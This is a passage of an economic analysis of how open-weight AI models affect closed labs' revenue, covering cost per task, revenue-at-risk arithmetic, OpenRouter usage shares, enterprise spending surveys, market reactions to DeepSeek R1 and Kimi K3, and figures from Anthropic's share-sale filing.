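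The cost of a task can rise even when a lab cuts its prices. Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated that Anthropic's 75% cut in the price of cached input saved about $1.40 per task on Fable 5.1. But the model produced about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5, so the cost per task still rose from $3.14 to $3.76. Cost also depends on the effort setting, which customers can choose. Going from the second-highest setting to the highest raised Fable 5.1's score by one point, from 65 to 66, and its cost by $1.04 per task. Anthropic cut the prices of input, output and cached input by a further 20% with *Claude Fable 5.2*, but a task becomes 20% cheaper only if the new model uses no more tokens than Fable 5.1.

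Artificial Analysis published the scores and costs below between June and September 2026. It changed its method at the end of July, which raised its cost estimates slightly, so the costs published before then are a little low in comparison.

| Model | Weights | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 66 | $3.76 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 66 | about $1.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 61 | $2.34 |
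| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 59 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 57 | $0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 56 | $1.80 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 51 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 44 | $0.04 |

Kimi K3 lowered Anthropic's price ceiling only slightly below where OpenAI had already put it. K3 was about half the price of Opus 4.8, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored two points higher than K3 for ten cents more. A customer who wanted that level of ability and found Anthropic too expensive could therefore save nearly as much by moving to OpenAI. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, up from $4 for K2.6 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The much cheaper open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were also clearly weaker.

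On the later version of the index, K3 cost $2.00 per task at its highest effort setting, while Opus 5 cost $1.10 at its lowest. A closed lab can evidently compete on cost without launching a new model, although low effort usually means a lower score, so the lower cost alone does not make Opus 5 the better buy. Artificial Analysis puts Fable 5.1 at $4.47 per task at low effort on a later version of the index. Long projects cost more. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026), an average AA-Briefcase task costs $17.79 with Opus 5 and $22.30 with Fable 5.

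These figures are costs per attempt. Dividing them by the success rate gives the cost per success, which can change which model is cheaper. If one model costs $0.94 per attempt and succeeds half the time, each success costs $1.88. If another costs $1.04 and succeeds 60% of the time, each success costs $1.73. Neither figure includes the time somebody spends finding the failures.

### Whether open models still lead at low cost

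*The Price of Progress* contains the most systematic comparison of open and closed models on cost and quality together. It combines past token prices from Artificial Analysis' website, which the researchers recovered through the Internet Archive, with Epoch AI's record of how many tokens each model used on each benchmark. It multiplies the tokens by the lowest available price to get the cost of running the benchmark. For GPQA-Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, this produced 138 prices for 93 models.

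*The Price of Progress* then plots each model's error rate against its cost and picks out the models that no other model beats on both. These models form the Pareto frontier, the set from which a buyer who cares only about cost and accuracy would choose. In November 2025, open models made up most of the frontier at low and middle cost, while the models with the lowest error rates were mostly closed. This finding comes from GPQA-Diamond alone. The study could not make the same comparison for practical programming, the work that matters most to labs' revenue, because almost all the models Epoch had tested on it were closed.

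A year later, the pattern still holds. Closed models have the highest scores on Artificial Analysis' index. At the cheap end, the software developer Willison (2026) wrote in August that a new version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, at $0.14 per million input tokens, might be the best value of any model. The Decoder reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 12 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro on a set of business strategy and operations tests, but cost over 100 times as much per task.

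In the middle, the lead of open models is much less secure. By the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly more capable than K3 and slightly more expensive, so neither was clearly the better choice. The index consists largely of long agentic tasks, while GPQA-Diamond consists of short questions, so this comparison is not a clean test of the 2025 finding. But long tasks are closer to what businesses now pay for, which makes the newer comparison more useful for estimating a lab's revenue at risk.

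### Revenue at risk

To turn these measurements into money, the analyst divides the lab's revenue by type of work, because a gap that is decisive for one type may be irrelevant for another. For each type, let r be the revenue it brings in and m the share that customers would move to an open model. Let d be the price cut the lab has to make on the revenue that stays. The loss is:

Σ r·m + d·Σ r(1 − m)

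The first sum is the revenue that leaves, and the rest is the discount on what remains.

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. A lab has revenue of 100, of which 50 comes from coding agents, 30 from routine work such as sorting and summarizing, and 20 from regulated work such as banking and medicine. If it loses 10% of the coding revenue, 50% of the routine revenue and 5% of the regulated revenue, its total revenue falls by 5 + 15 + 1 = 21. If it also has to cut prices by 10% on the remaining 79, it loses another 7.9, for a total loss of 28.9.

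The table shows what happens to the total when each input in turn rises by ten percentage points.

| Input | From | To | Total loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding revenue that moves | 10% | 20% | 33.4 | +4.5 |
| Routine revenue that moves | 50% | 60% | 31.6 | +2.7 |
| Regulated revenue that moves | 5% | 15% | 30.7 | +1.8 |
| Price cut on what stays | 10% | 20% | 36.8 | +7.9 |

The price cut matters most because it applies to all of the remaining revenue (79), while even the coding estimate applies to only 50. Estimating the discount therefore deserves more effort than predicting which customers might leave.

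The discount is also the hardest input to estimate. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes two possibilities. Under "sticky" pricing, contracts, compliance rules and switching costs hold up the price of premium work whatever happens to the price of simple work. Under "coupled" pricing, customers send so much work to the cheapest adequate model that premium prices fall in proportion. If the price of simple work fell by 40%, the example lab would lose 21 under fully sticky pricing and 52.6 under fully coupled pricing. Matsuoka's paper is a scenario exercise and does not show which will happen.

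*The Price of Progress* offers some evidence on how fast competition lowers prices. Hosts of open models have thin margins, so the study attributes the fall in their prices mostly to technical progress, and any faster fall across the whole market partly to competition. Among models on the frontier, the price of a given level of performance on a science test fell by a factor of 5.3 a year across all models and 4.6 across open models alone. On a mathematics test, the factors were 11.7 and 4.7. Taken at face value, these figures imply that competition lowered prices by about 13% a year in science and 60% in mathematics, but the margins of error are so wide that the true effect could be zero in either case. These are also prices for a fixed level of performance, which fall faster than the prices of labs' current models.

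The coding estimate matters more than the other two because coding brings in half of the example lab's revenue. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding and agentic tasks that took Anthropic to more than $65 billion in annualized revenue. If so, the 10% estimate for coding may be too low. At 30%, the total loss would be 37.9.

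Measuring revenue rather than tokens is also important. Matsuoka considers it plausible that premium work makes up 10% to 20% of all tokens, and in the coupled scenario prices it at seven times as much as simple work. On those assumptions, premium work would bring in 44% to 64% of revenue, so a lab could lose most of its traffic to open models and still keep about half of its income.

The inputs also affect each other. A lab that refuses to cut prices earns more from each customer it keeps but loses more customers. If the example lab kept its prices and 25% of its coding revenue moved as a result, it would lose 28.5, almost the same as before. It would lose less if it could limit the 10% cut to the routine work that stays, for example by lowering the price of only its small model. The discount would then cost 1.5, and the total loss would be 22.5.

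Gross profit falls faster than revenue because customers who stay at a lower price cost as much to serve as before. The lab saves on chips only when customers leave. If serving customers takes half of the example lab's revenue, its gross profit starts at 50. After losing 28.9 in revenue, the lab has revenue of 71.1 and serving costs of 39.5, which leaves a gross profit of 31.6. Revenue has fallen by 29%, but gross profit, which has to pay for the lab's next model, has fallen by 37%.

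The calculation compares two versions of the same year, one with strong open models and one without, so a loss in the comparison does not mean revenue will shrink over time. If the market doubled in the meantime, the example lab's revenue would rise from 100 to about 142. Lower prices may also lead the remaining customers to use more, which would recover part of the discount.

### Where the estimates go wrong

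Developers can tune their models to well-known tests. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and suggests that developers of open models may work harder to raise scores on public ones. Distillation from closed models may also narrow the gap, though that narrowing is real to the extent that distillation passes on real abilities. An analyst who relies on public scores will underestimate the gap and so overestimate how much revenue could move. Private tests reduce the problem. Artificial Analysis, for example, uses 657 unpublished tasks to test how well models automate office software. A customer can do better by running both models on a sample of its own past work.

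Labs do not always release their best models, which also makes the measured gap too small. Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos 5 to the public, so outside testers could not evaluate it, as *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* points out. A model that nobody can buy does not raise this year's prices, so the right comparison for current prices is between models on sale. Over the next few years, however, an unreleased model is valuable because the lab can release it when an open model gets too close.

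Safety restrictions also complicate the comparison. When Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5 before its launch, about 8% of the tasks triggered Anthropic's safeguards and went to the older Opus 4.8 instead. Through the API, the same safeguards could produce a refusal. An estimate of the model's value to customers should include such cases, even though testers measuring its capability will try to exclude them.

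The largest error comes from assuming that customers will adopt any substitute that is technically good enough. If an open model could do 80% of the example lab's routine work but only 50% would actually move, an analyst who enters 80% would estimate a loss of 37 instead of 28.9. Cloutier and colleagues recall that DeepSeek's R1 caused a sensation in January 2025, but they think nobody used it for economically valuable work. Customers may also have practical objections that a score leaves out. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Kimi K3 took about 2.5 times as long as Claude Fable 5 on long knowledge-work tasks, which could matter more than price to someone waiting for the result.

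The opposite mistake is to count only the customers who leave. Suppose none of the example lab's customers left, but all of them used an open model to negotiate a 30% discount. The lab would lose 30 in revenue, slightly more than in the original example, while its market share stayed the same.

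## What usage data and share prices show about exposure

The estimates of revenue at risk depend on guesses about how customers will behave. Two kinds of evidence can help check the estimates. Purchase records show which models customers chose when free ones were available. How share prices moved when a strong new open model came out shows which companies investors expected it to hurt.

### What customers use on an open marketplace

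*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of purchases, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, the marketplace where 26 hosts competed to sell Zhipu's model. Most of that use was between November 2024 and November 2025. The researchers knew the model, time, length and cost of each request, but not its text. They inferred what people were doing from a classifier that OpenRouter ran on about 0.25% of requests.

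Open-weight models handled about a third of the platform's tokens by late 2025. More than half of those tokens went to role-play, such as interactive stories and games, and 15% to 20% went to programming. Closed models handled most of the platform's programming, and Anthropic received more than 60% of the spending on programming for most of the period.

Some expensive models and some cheap ones were used heavily. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about $2 per million tokens and was used roughly twice as much as DeepSeek's V3, which cost $0.39. One small Qwen model cost $0.05 but had only about one nine-thousandth of Claude's traffic. Across all the models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that demand is "relatively price-inelastic" and that closed labs can still charge a premium for critical work.

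The second conclusion may be right, but the data does not establish the first. Price elasticity is the percentage change in use that a 1% change in price causes when everything else stays the same. The study compares different models, and the expensive ones are usually better. Suppose use depends on price and quality like this:

log(use) = a − e·log(price) + b·quality

If the true price elasticity is e, each unit of quality raises log(use) by b at a given price, and quality rises by g for each unit of log(price), then a line fitted to price and use alone has a slope of −e + bg. The study's slope is about −0.06. This would fit an elasticity of 0.06 if quality had no effect on use, or an elasticity of 2 if bg were 1.94.

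The lower figure is also hard to believe. With an elasticity of 0.06, a lab that doubled its price would lose 4% of its usage and collect 92% more revenue. Labs may keep prices down to win customers, but they probably wouldn't give up that much revenue to do it.

Comparing prices and usage over time gives an elasticity of about 2.2, more than 30 times the earlier figure. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), the average price per token fell 84% between early January and late November 2026, while paid usage grew 52-fold. This estimate doesn't isolate the effect of price either, because new customers joined, models improved and agents took over much of the traffic. A better test would change the price of one model for some customers and not for others.

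The study also followed customers after they first tried a model. In the most loyal groups, early users of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, about 40% were still active in the fifth month. Aubakirova and colleagues argue that customers stay with the first model that solves a problem for them. But even in these groups, most customers had stopped using the model by the fifth month, though some may have moved to the same lab's next model.

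OpenRouter's customers are not typical, since they can switch much more easily than a bank with a long contract can. The data also leaves out ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions and whatever companies buy directly from the labs. These gaps probably make open models look more popular than they are, but the data also leaves out companies that run open models on their own chips, which has the opposite effect.

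### How quickly the shares changed

In late 2025, Aubakirova and colleagues described a share of roughly 30% for open models as an equilibrium, but OpenRouter reports that the share rose from 31% of tokens in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of November 23, 2026. American companies took part in the shift, sending about 58% of their OpenRouter tokens through Chinese models in July, three times the share in mid-January, according to 华尔街见闻's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*.

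Spending moved much less. Closed models still account for nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter, which implies that a closed token costs about ten times as much as an open one. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had about 12% of the tokens and roughly half the spending.

Buyers' accounts fit this division. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* describes businesses that send routine coding, summaries and customer service to cheap models and keep premium ones for their hardest problems. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, compared using a frontier model for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods".

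The data on agents is less encouraging for closed labs, which expect agents to bring much of their growth. In early January, accounts that behaved like agents paid more per million tokens than accounts that behaved like people ($1.00 against $0.82). By November they paid much less ($0.12 against $0.41), and they accounted for 79% of tokens but only 54% of spending. Some of the fall in price may come from the lower price of cached input, but agents were also behind much of the move to open models.

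### What companies say they spend

Surveys cover the corporate customers that OpenRouter mostly misses. *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (Menlo Ventures, 2026) estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of business spending on model APIs, up from 40% a year earlier. OpenAI's share rose from 27% to 31% and Google's fell from 21% to 9%. The Chinese journalist 岳 (2026) reports in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* that the survey covered nearly 400 American decision-makers in September 2026. Over the previous year, open models' share of usage rose from 11% to 19%, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%.

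The two trends are compatible because open models had become so cheap, averaging $0.13 per million tokens compared with $0.70 for closed models. If businesses had bought all those open-model tokens at the closed-model price, closed suppliers would have earned about 23% more. Closed suppliers probably lost much less revenue than that, because businesses would have bought far fewer tokens at five times the price.

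Menlo has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter, so it has an interest in these results. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, an early 2026 survey of 100 very large companies by the venture capital firm a16z, instead put OpenAI first, with about 56% of spending. a16z has invested in OpenAI, so each firm ranked a company it partly owns first. Differences in method could explain this without either firm having distorted its figures, since they surveyed different companies at different times and Menlo counted only API spending. Still, neither ranking is settled. The finding that Anthropic was gaining share is more credible, because a16z reported it too, despite its stake in a competitor.

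Payment records are less prone to this problem. Ramp, which provides company payment cards, tracks what its customers spend on AI. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports that 6.1% of Ramp's AI-buying customers paid for platforms that serve open and Chinese models in July, up from 4.5% in January. Spending by Ramp's heaviest AI buyers peaked in July, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026), so slower growth at a closed lab does not necessarily mean that its customers have moved to open models.

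### Two releases from China

Share prices are a different kind of evidence because they depend on the profits investors expect over many years. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, Bank of Italy, 2026) compares how markets responded to two Chinese models, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

DeepSeek published R1 on January 20, 2025. The model roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science but cost $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek also said that the computing for R1's base model had cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments, while an outside estimate for GPT-4 was $79 million. Analysts later questioned DeepSeek's account, but at the time it gave investors a reason to think that AI developers might need far fewer chips.

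Moonshot introduced K3 on July 16, 2026, without a comparable claim about costs. K3 came third on Artificial Analysis' index, and PYMNTS's *Moonshot Halts New Kimi K3 Subscriptions as Demand Overwhelms Compute* quotes Moonshot's admission that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. K3's tokens cost $3 for input and $15 for output, about half of Sol's prices. But K3 used a lot of tokens, so running the whole index on it cost $2,437, which was 29% less than on Sol and 3.4 times as much as on Zhipu's GLM-5.2. The saving over Sol was only about 10% on Artificial Analysis' cost per task. Taboga, who calls K3 "a near-frontier model priced like one", found it the slowest of the six models he compared.

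The table shows how much prices changed between the market close on the first and last day of each period.

| | R1, January 24–27, 2025 | K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 index | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
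| Zhipu | not yet listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1% |
| OpenAI (futures) | not available | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | not available | −1.8% |

The broad market fell by almost the same amount after R1 and after K3, but different companies lost the most. Taboga thinks investors took R1 as news about how many chips AI would need, and K3 as news that there was one more credible supplier of frontier-level models at existing prices. Another supplier is bad for companies that sell similar models and have little else. Alibaba and Tencent also develop open models, but they have what Teece calls complementary assets, in this case distribution, infrastructure and customers, which help them make money from any good model.

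Taboga lists five things that can protect an established lab even when a rival gives away a comparable model:

- **Bundling.** Customers buy a working service, which includes software that directs the model, tools, search, computing capacity and a contract. Published weights supply none of these.
- **Switching costs.** Customers have saved histories, permissions and connections to other software that they would have to rebuild.
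- **Differentiation.** Labs sell ranges of models with different speeds, prices, formats and styles, so a rival that matches one model doesn't replace the whole range.
- **Trust.** Banks, hospitals and governments want a supplier they can audit and hold liable.
- **Private information.** A lab learns from its customers' conversations and corrections, although distillation may let rivals obtain some of the benefit.

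Taboga's main evidence for switching costs is that closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025, even though they cost $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models that performed about 90% as well. But customers could have paid the difference for quality alone. The ceiling formula shows that, on a valuable task, a ten-percentage-point advantage in success rate can be worth many times the price of the model. Taboga also gives a counterexample, the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

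### Other explanations for the losses

Taboga does not run a formal event study, which would estimate how a share normally moves with the market and then test whether its fall around the event was unusually large. He says his figures are not estimates of cause and effect.

The R1 period was bound to show a large fall, because it begins four days after R1's release and covers only the Monday when chip shares crashed. The K3 period covers two trading days, so the Nasdaq 100's similar falls in the two periods are not quite comparable. Zhipu and MiniMax were not listed in January 2025, so Chinese labs like them may have lost just as much value after R1 without it showing in a share price.

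Other news was also moving markets. Both periods were during earnings seasons, and in July 2026 investors were reassessing chip companies while the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. This makes it hard to say how much K3 contributed to the falls in Nvidia or the Nasdaq, but other news is a less convincing explanation for Zhipu's fall. Even if Zhipu's shares usually moved three times as far as the Nasdaq 100, the market would account for only about 9 points of its 35-point fall. MiniMax is less clear, because under the same assumption the market would account for more than half of its fall.

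The figures for Anthropic and OpenAI are the least reliable in the table, although they matter most for pure-play labs. Both companies were still private, so Taboga used futures, contracts that let traders bet on a company's value before its shares are listed. These traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, where a few traders can move the price. Later analyses will have better data for Anthropic because its shares are now listed. CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) that the company raised $81.3 billion in its November 2026 share sale, and Stan reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) that the shares closed their first day at just over $97.

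Even if the prices are accurate, complementary assets may not explain why some companies' shares did better than others. Zhipu and MiniMax also made the closest substitutes for K3. Before K3, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was the highest-scoring open model, and MiniMax's M3 was the only one that accepted images and video directly. K3 gave customers who wanted the best open model a reason to leave Zhipu, whatever other assets it owned.

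Alibaba's small loss does not show that its model business was less exposed, because its shares mostly reflect the value of online retail and cloud computing. If its Qwen models made up 2% of the company's value and lost 35% of their worth, as Zhipu did, Alibaba's shares would fall by 0.7%, matching the fall in the table. In that case, diversification would have protected Alibaba's shareholders but not its model business.

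The American companies do not follow the pattern either. Alphabet and Meta own far more complementary assets than Anthropic, but their shares fell further than its futures did. OpenAI comes closest to a real test because it depends mainly on selling models, and its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only two points above K3. However, it also has a huge audience. Its 5.0% fall fits Taboga's explanation, but Sol still scored higher than K3, while GLM-5.2 scored six points lower, so the difference in quality could also explain the result.

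Substitution is the simpler explanation for the losses at Zhipu and MiniMax, and complementary assets may have helped OpenAI. The distinction matters because a pure-play lab can survive an open model that matches its own if its distribution and contracts protect it, but has no protection left if it relied only on model quality.

It is also unclear whether investors were reacting to free weights. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Moonshot did not plan to publish Kimi's weights until July 27, ten days after the period in the table ended. Investors may have anticipated the release, but a closed model of the same quality might have had a similar effect.

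### What happened afterwards

Demand for chips did not fall after R1. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Cheaper models led customers to use many more tokens, and reasoning models and agents needed more tokens per task. American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, also published open models.

Taboga uses OpenRouter data to track the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Their combined share of tokens was 64% in the week R1 came out and 62% a year later, but had fallen to 23% by the week of July 20, 2026. Their total usage still grew almost 40-fold over the 18 months because the market expanded so quickly.

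K3's first problem was a shortage of computing capacity. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions on July 19, according to Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026). Requests over 48 hours had nearly reached the limits of Moonshot's computing clusters, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026). The company reserved its capacity for existing subscribers and planned to reopen subscriptions gradually.

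Taboga treats the pause as evidence that a good model is not a complete product. That is true of Moonshot's own service, but it protects closed labs less than it seems to. Once Moonshot had published the weights, any host with spare chips could serve K3 to the customers Moonshot had turned away, so a shortage at the developer limits its income more than it limits the use of its model.

Moonshot sought investors despite the shortage. It had hired Goldman Sachs and China International Capital Corporation to discuss a Hong Kong listing, according to The Standard's *China's Moonshot pauses Kimi subscriptions amid hot demand, IPO push*. Its reported valuation was about $30 billion, or 100 times its June annual recurring revenue.

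American labs responded within days. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which scored higher than K3, and Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast and efficient model. Some commentators suspected that the labs had been holding back finished models. Taboga found no public evidence of this, though the timing was consistent with it. K3's release also set off a policy dispute in Washington about Chinese models.

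Taboga expects the industry to develop as software did after the 1990s, when free programs such as Linux shifted profits without eliminating them. Microsoft sold cloud services that ran Linux, and Oracle bought the company behind MySQL, a free competitor to its own database. He acknowledges that companies whose main product became free could still lose heavily. The successful firms in his examples had something else to sell, so the precedent is more reassuring for Google than for a pure-play lab.

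### Where buyers and investors agree

Buyers and investors both seem to have treated K3 mainly as a threat to other open models. By September, Kimi models accounted for 61% of American businesses' spending on open models, compared with 11% for Zhipu's GLM and 3% for Qwen, according to 岳. Anthropic's share of API spending was higher than a year earlier. Both results are consistent with the July share prices, though a September survey cannot show how much of Kimi's share came from K3.

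Share prices and usage moved at different times. Investors reacted sharply to R1, but the share of OpenRouter traffic going to leading closed models hardly changed in the following year. That share then fell by 39 percentage points in six months, and most of the drop came before K3 appeared. Investors also expected R1 to hurt Nvidia, but customers went on to use more chips than ever.

The evidence on customer loyalty also conflicts. Taboga's account of switching costs implies that customers will be slow to leave, but OpenRouter's customers moved most of their tokens within a year. The most likely reason is that they moved cheap work and left the expensive work in place. If so, they could still move the expensive work once open models are good enough for it.

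The discount that closed labs give to customers who stay made the largest difference in the revenue-at-risk calculation, but neither usage data nor share prices measure it directly. Menlo's survey allows a rough estimate. In 2025, open models had 11% of usage and 6% of spending, so a closed token cost about 1.9 times as much as an open one. The average open price then fell by about two-thirds to $0.13, so it had been about $0.39. The closed price was therefore about $0.75 in 2025, compared with $0.70 in 2026.

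Closed prices therefore seem to have barely moved while open prices fell sharply, which is closer to Matsuoka's "sticky" pricing than to his "coupled" pricing. The estimate is rough, since rounding alone could put the 2025 price anywhere from $0.60 to $0.95. The average closed price could also have stayed the same even if the labs had cut the price of every model they sold, provided customers moved their cheapest work to open models and chose more expensive closed models for the rest.

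## Profit from staying ahead

Closed labs' prices may have held up in 2026 partly because the labs keep replacing what they sell. By the time an open model matches a closed one, the lab is selling a better model and can charge for the difference again. A lab could in principle profit from a series of short leads, but whether it does depends on how long each lead lasts and how much the next model costs to develop.

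### What a lead is worth

Suppose a lab spends F to develop a model and sells it for T months. For the first L months the model is better than anything else on the market, and the lab makes a gross profit of g a month. Then competitors catch up, the lab has to cut its price or lose customers, and its gross profit falls to h a month. Over the model's life, the lab makes:

L·g + (T − L)·h − F

Suppose the model costs $15 billion to develop and sells for 12 months, with a gross profit of $4 billion a month during the lead and $0.5 billion a month afterwards.

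| Months in the lead | Gross profit during the lead | Gross profit afterwards | Profit after development cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $24.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $12.0 billion |
| 3 | $12.0 billion | $4.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 2 | $8.0 billion | $5.0 billion | −$2.0 billion |
| 0 | $0 | $6.0 billion | −$9.0 billion |

Each extra month in the lead adds g − h, or $3.5 billion, to the lab's profit. The lab breaks even when L equals (F − T·h)/(g − h), which is about 2.6 months here. If its investors require a 15% annual return, it needs a profit of $2.25 billion and therefore a lead of about 3.2 months. A three-month lead would earn a profit but not an excess return.

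On these numbers, a lab needs a six-month lead with slightly more than half of its models to earn enough for its investors. A lab that gets that lead with one model and no lead with the next makes $12 billion and then loses $9 billion. Its average profit of $1.5 billion per model is again too little.

The formula treats "competitors" as a single group, but a lab usually loses its lead over other closed labs before it loses its lead over open models. Suppose the lab is alone at the front for one month, level with a closed competitor for the next five, and level with open models for the last six. It ends up with a profit of $2 billion if it makes $2 billion a month in the middle period, but loses $3 billion if harder price competition between the two closed labs reduces that to $1 billion a month. A comfortable lead over open models may therefore be worth little to a lab with a close rival.

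Development costs are also rising. *Three theses on AI value capture* (Garicano and Saa-Requejo, Silicon Continent) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a frontier model has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If F grew 2.4-fold and nothing else changed, the break-even lead would rise from 2.6 months to 8.6. If g and h also grew 2.4-fold, it would stay at 2.6 months. Short leads can therefore stay profitable as long as the market grows at least as fast as development costs.

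### How fast a model's revenue fades

Much of the evidence on these quantities comes from Anthropic's share sale. A company that wants to list its shares in the United States must first publish a detailed account of its business, usually on a form called an S-1. Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company added third-quarter results a week later.

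Model versions less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Armstrong (2026) concludes in *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?* that frontier models are assets with a "six-month half-life" and compares labs to film studios, which are only as good as their next movie. Azhar (2026) gives the same figure in *Anthropic’s S-1 in charts* and thinks new models set off growth.

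The 80% figure alone does not determine the half-life, because a company growing this fast would earn most of its revenue from recent models even if revenue from older ones declined slowly. Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, all of it from models released before April. In the third quarter, those same models brought in less than 20% of $17.0 billion, or under $3.4 billion. Their revenue therefore fell by at least 28% in six months, which implies a half-life of about a year or less. A six-month half-life would have left them with 14% of third-quarter revenue, which is consistent with the filing, but so are somewhat longer and much shorter half-lives.

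Most of the lost revenue probably went to newer Claude models, so the 80% does not measure how many customers leave. It also does not measure what they would pay for the latest model, because people will choose a better model when it is also cheaper. Garicano and Saa-Requejo give the price of Claude Opus 4.6 as $25 per million output tokens, while *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, lists the newer Opus 5.5 at $20. PitchBook puts the half-life of benchmark leads at six to 12 months but argues that switching costs do not fade in the same way. If so, a lab that missed a generation would lose some growth at first and its existing customers only later.

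Anthropic's net revenue retention, which compares what last year's customers pay now with what they paid then, was about 900%. Armstrong notes that the highest figure any listed software company had previously reported was Snowflake's 189%, and that the median is 110%. The comparison is loose because Anthropic's figure covers only "qualified customers" and leaves out individual subscribers on its Pro and Max plans.

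The figure also combines revenue lost from customers who left with revenue gained from customers who spent more. Suppose 100 customers each paid $1 last year. Retention is 900% if all of them now pay $9, and also if half have left and the other half pay $18. The filing's number shows that Anthropic's customers found a great deal more for Claude to do, but it is almost no help in estimating how many would stay if a competitor had the better model for a year.

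### Growth, prices and margins in 2026

The table uses figures from Sacra and Rijo. The first-quarter operating result and compute ratio come from subtracting later quarters from the totals.

| 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating result | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | 132% | −$1.7 billion | $1.40 |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | 144% | $1.0 billion | $2.08 |
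| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | 47% | −$0.6 billion | $1.72 |

Press reports before the amendment had put third-quarter growth at 45%. By either figure, growth was close to the 48% of the last quarter of 2025. Revenue growth also slowed in dollars, from $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third.

Mowshowitz blames the slowdown partly on the models. Users disliked several versions of Opus, data retention rules put some customers off Fable, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed people. Summer may also have reduced demand, and Anthropic cut off some customers for breaking its terms. Growth then picked up in October. Sacra puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $65 billion in July, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, reports about $71 billion in late September and $81 billion at the end of October. Armstrong tentatively credits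 Opus 5.5 for the faster growth.

This is roughly what one would expect if revenue depends on being ahead, but it is one episode with several possible causes. Anthropic also added $5.4 billion of quarterly revenue in a quarter that Mowshowitz considers a bad one for its models. A lab that lost its pricing power as soon as rivals caught up would have done worse. Anthropic's customers may have stayed loyal, or growth in the whole market may have raised its revenue, and the accounts do not show which.

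The filing does help estimate the discount that labs give to customers who stay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is 3.4% of what revenue would otherwise have been, and a reduction of that size every quarter would total about 13% a year. Some of the reduction may reflect lower costs, so competition probably accounts for only part of it.

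On the other hand, the $600 million would not include what customers save when a new model needs fewer tokens for the same job. Armstrong quotes Anthropic as claiming that each release cuts the cost per task by 25% to 45%. If customers kept all of that saving, they would have to buy 33% to 82% more work to keep Anthropic's revenue level. So far, they have easily done so. Artificial Analysis found at least one exception, Fable 5.1, which cost more per task than Fable 5.

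Profit margins are harder to interpret than growth. Anthropic's net loss in the third quarter was $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of that came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, which has little to do with selling models. The operating loss of $567 million included $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, the adjusted operating margin was 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter. Stock-based pay is a real cost to shareholders, so the true margin is below 15%.

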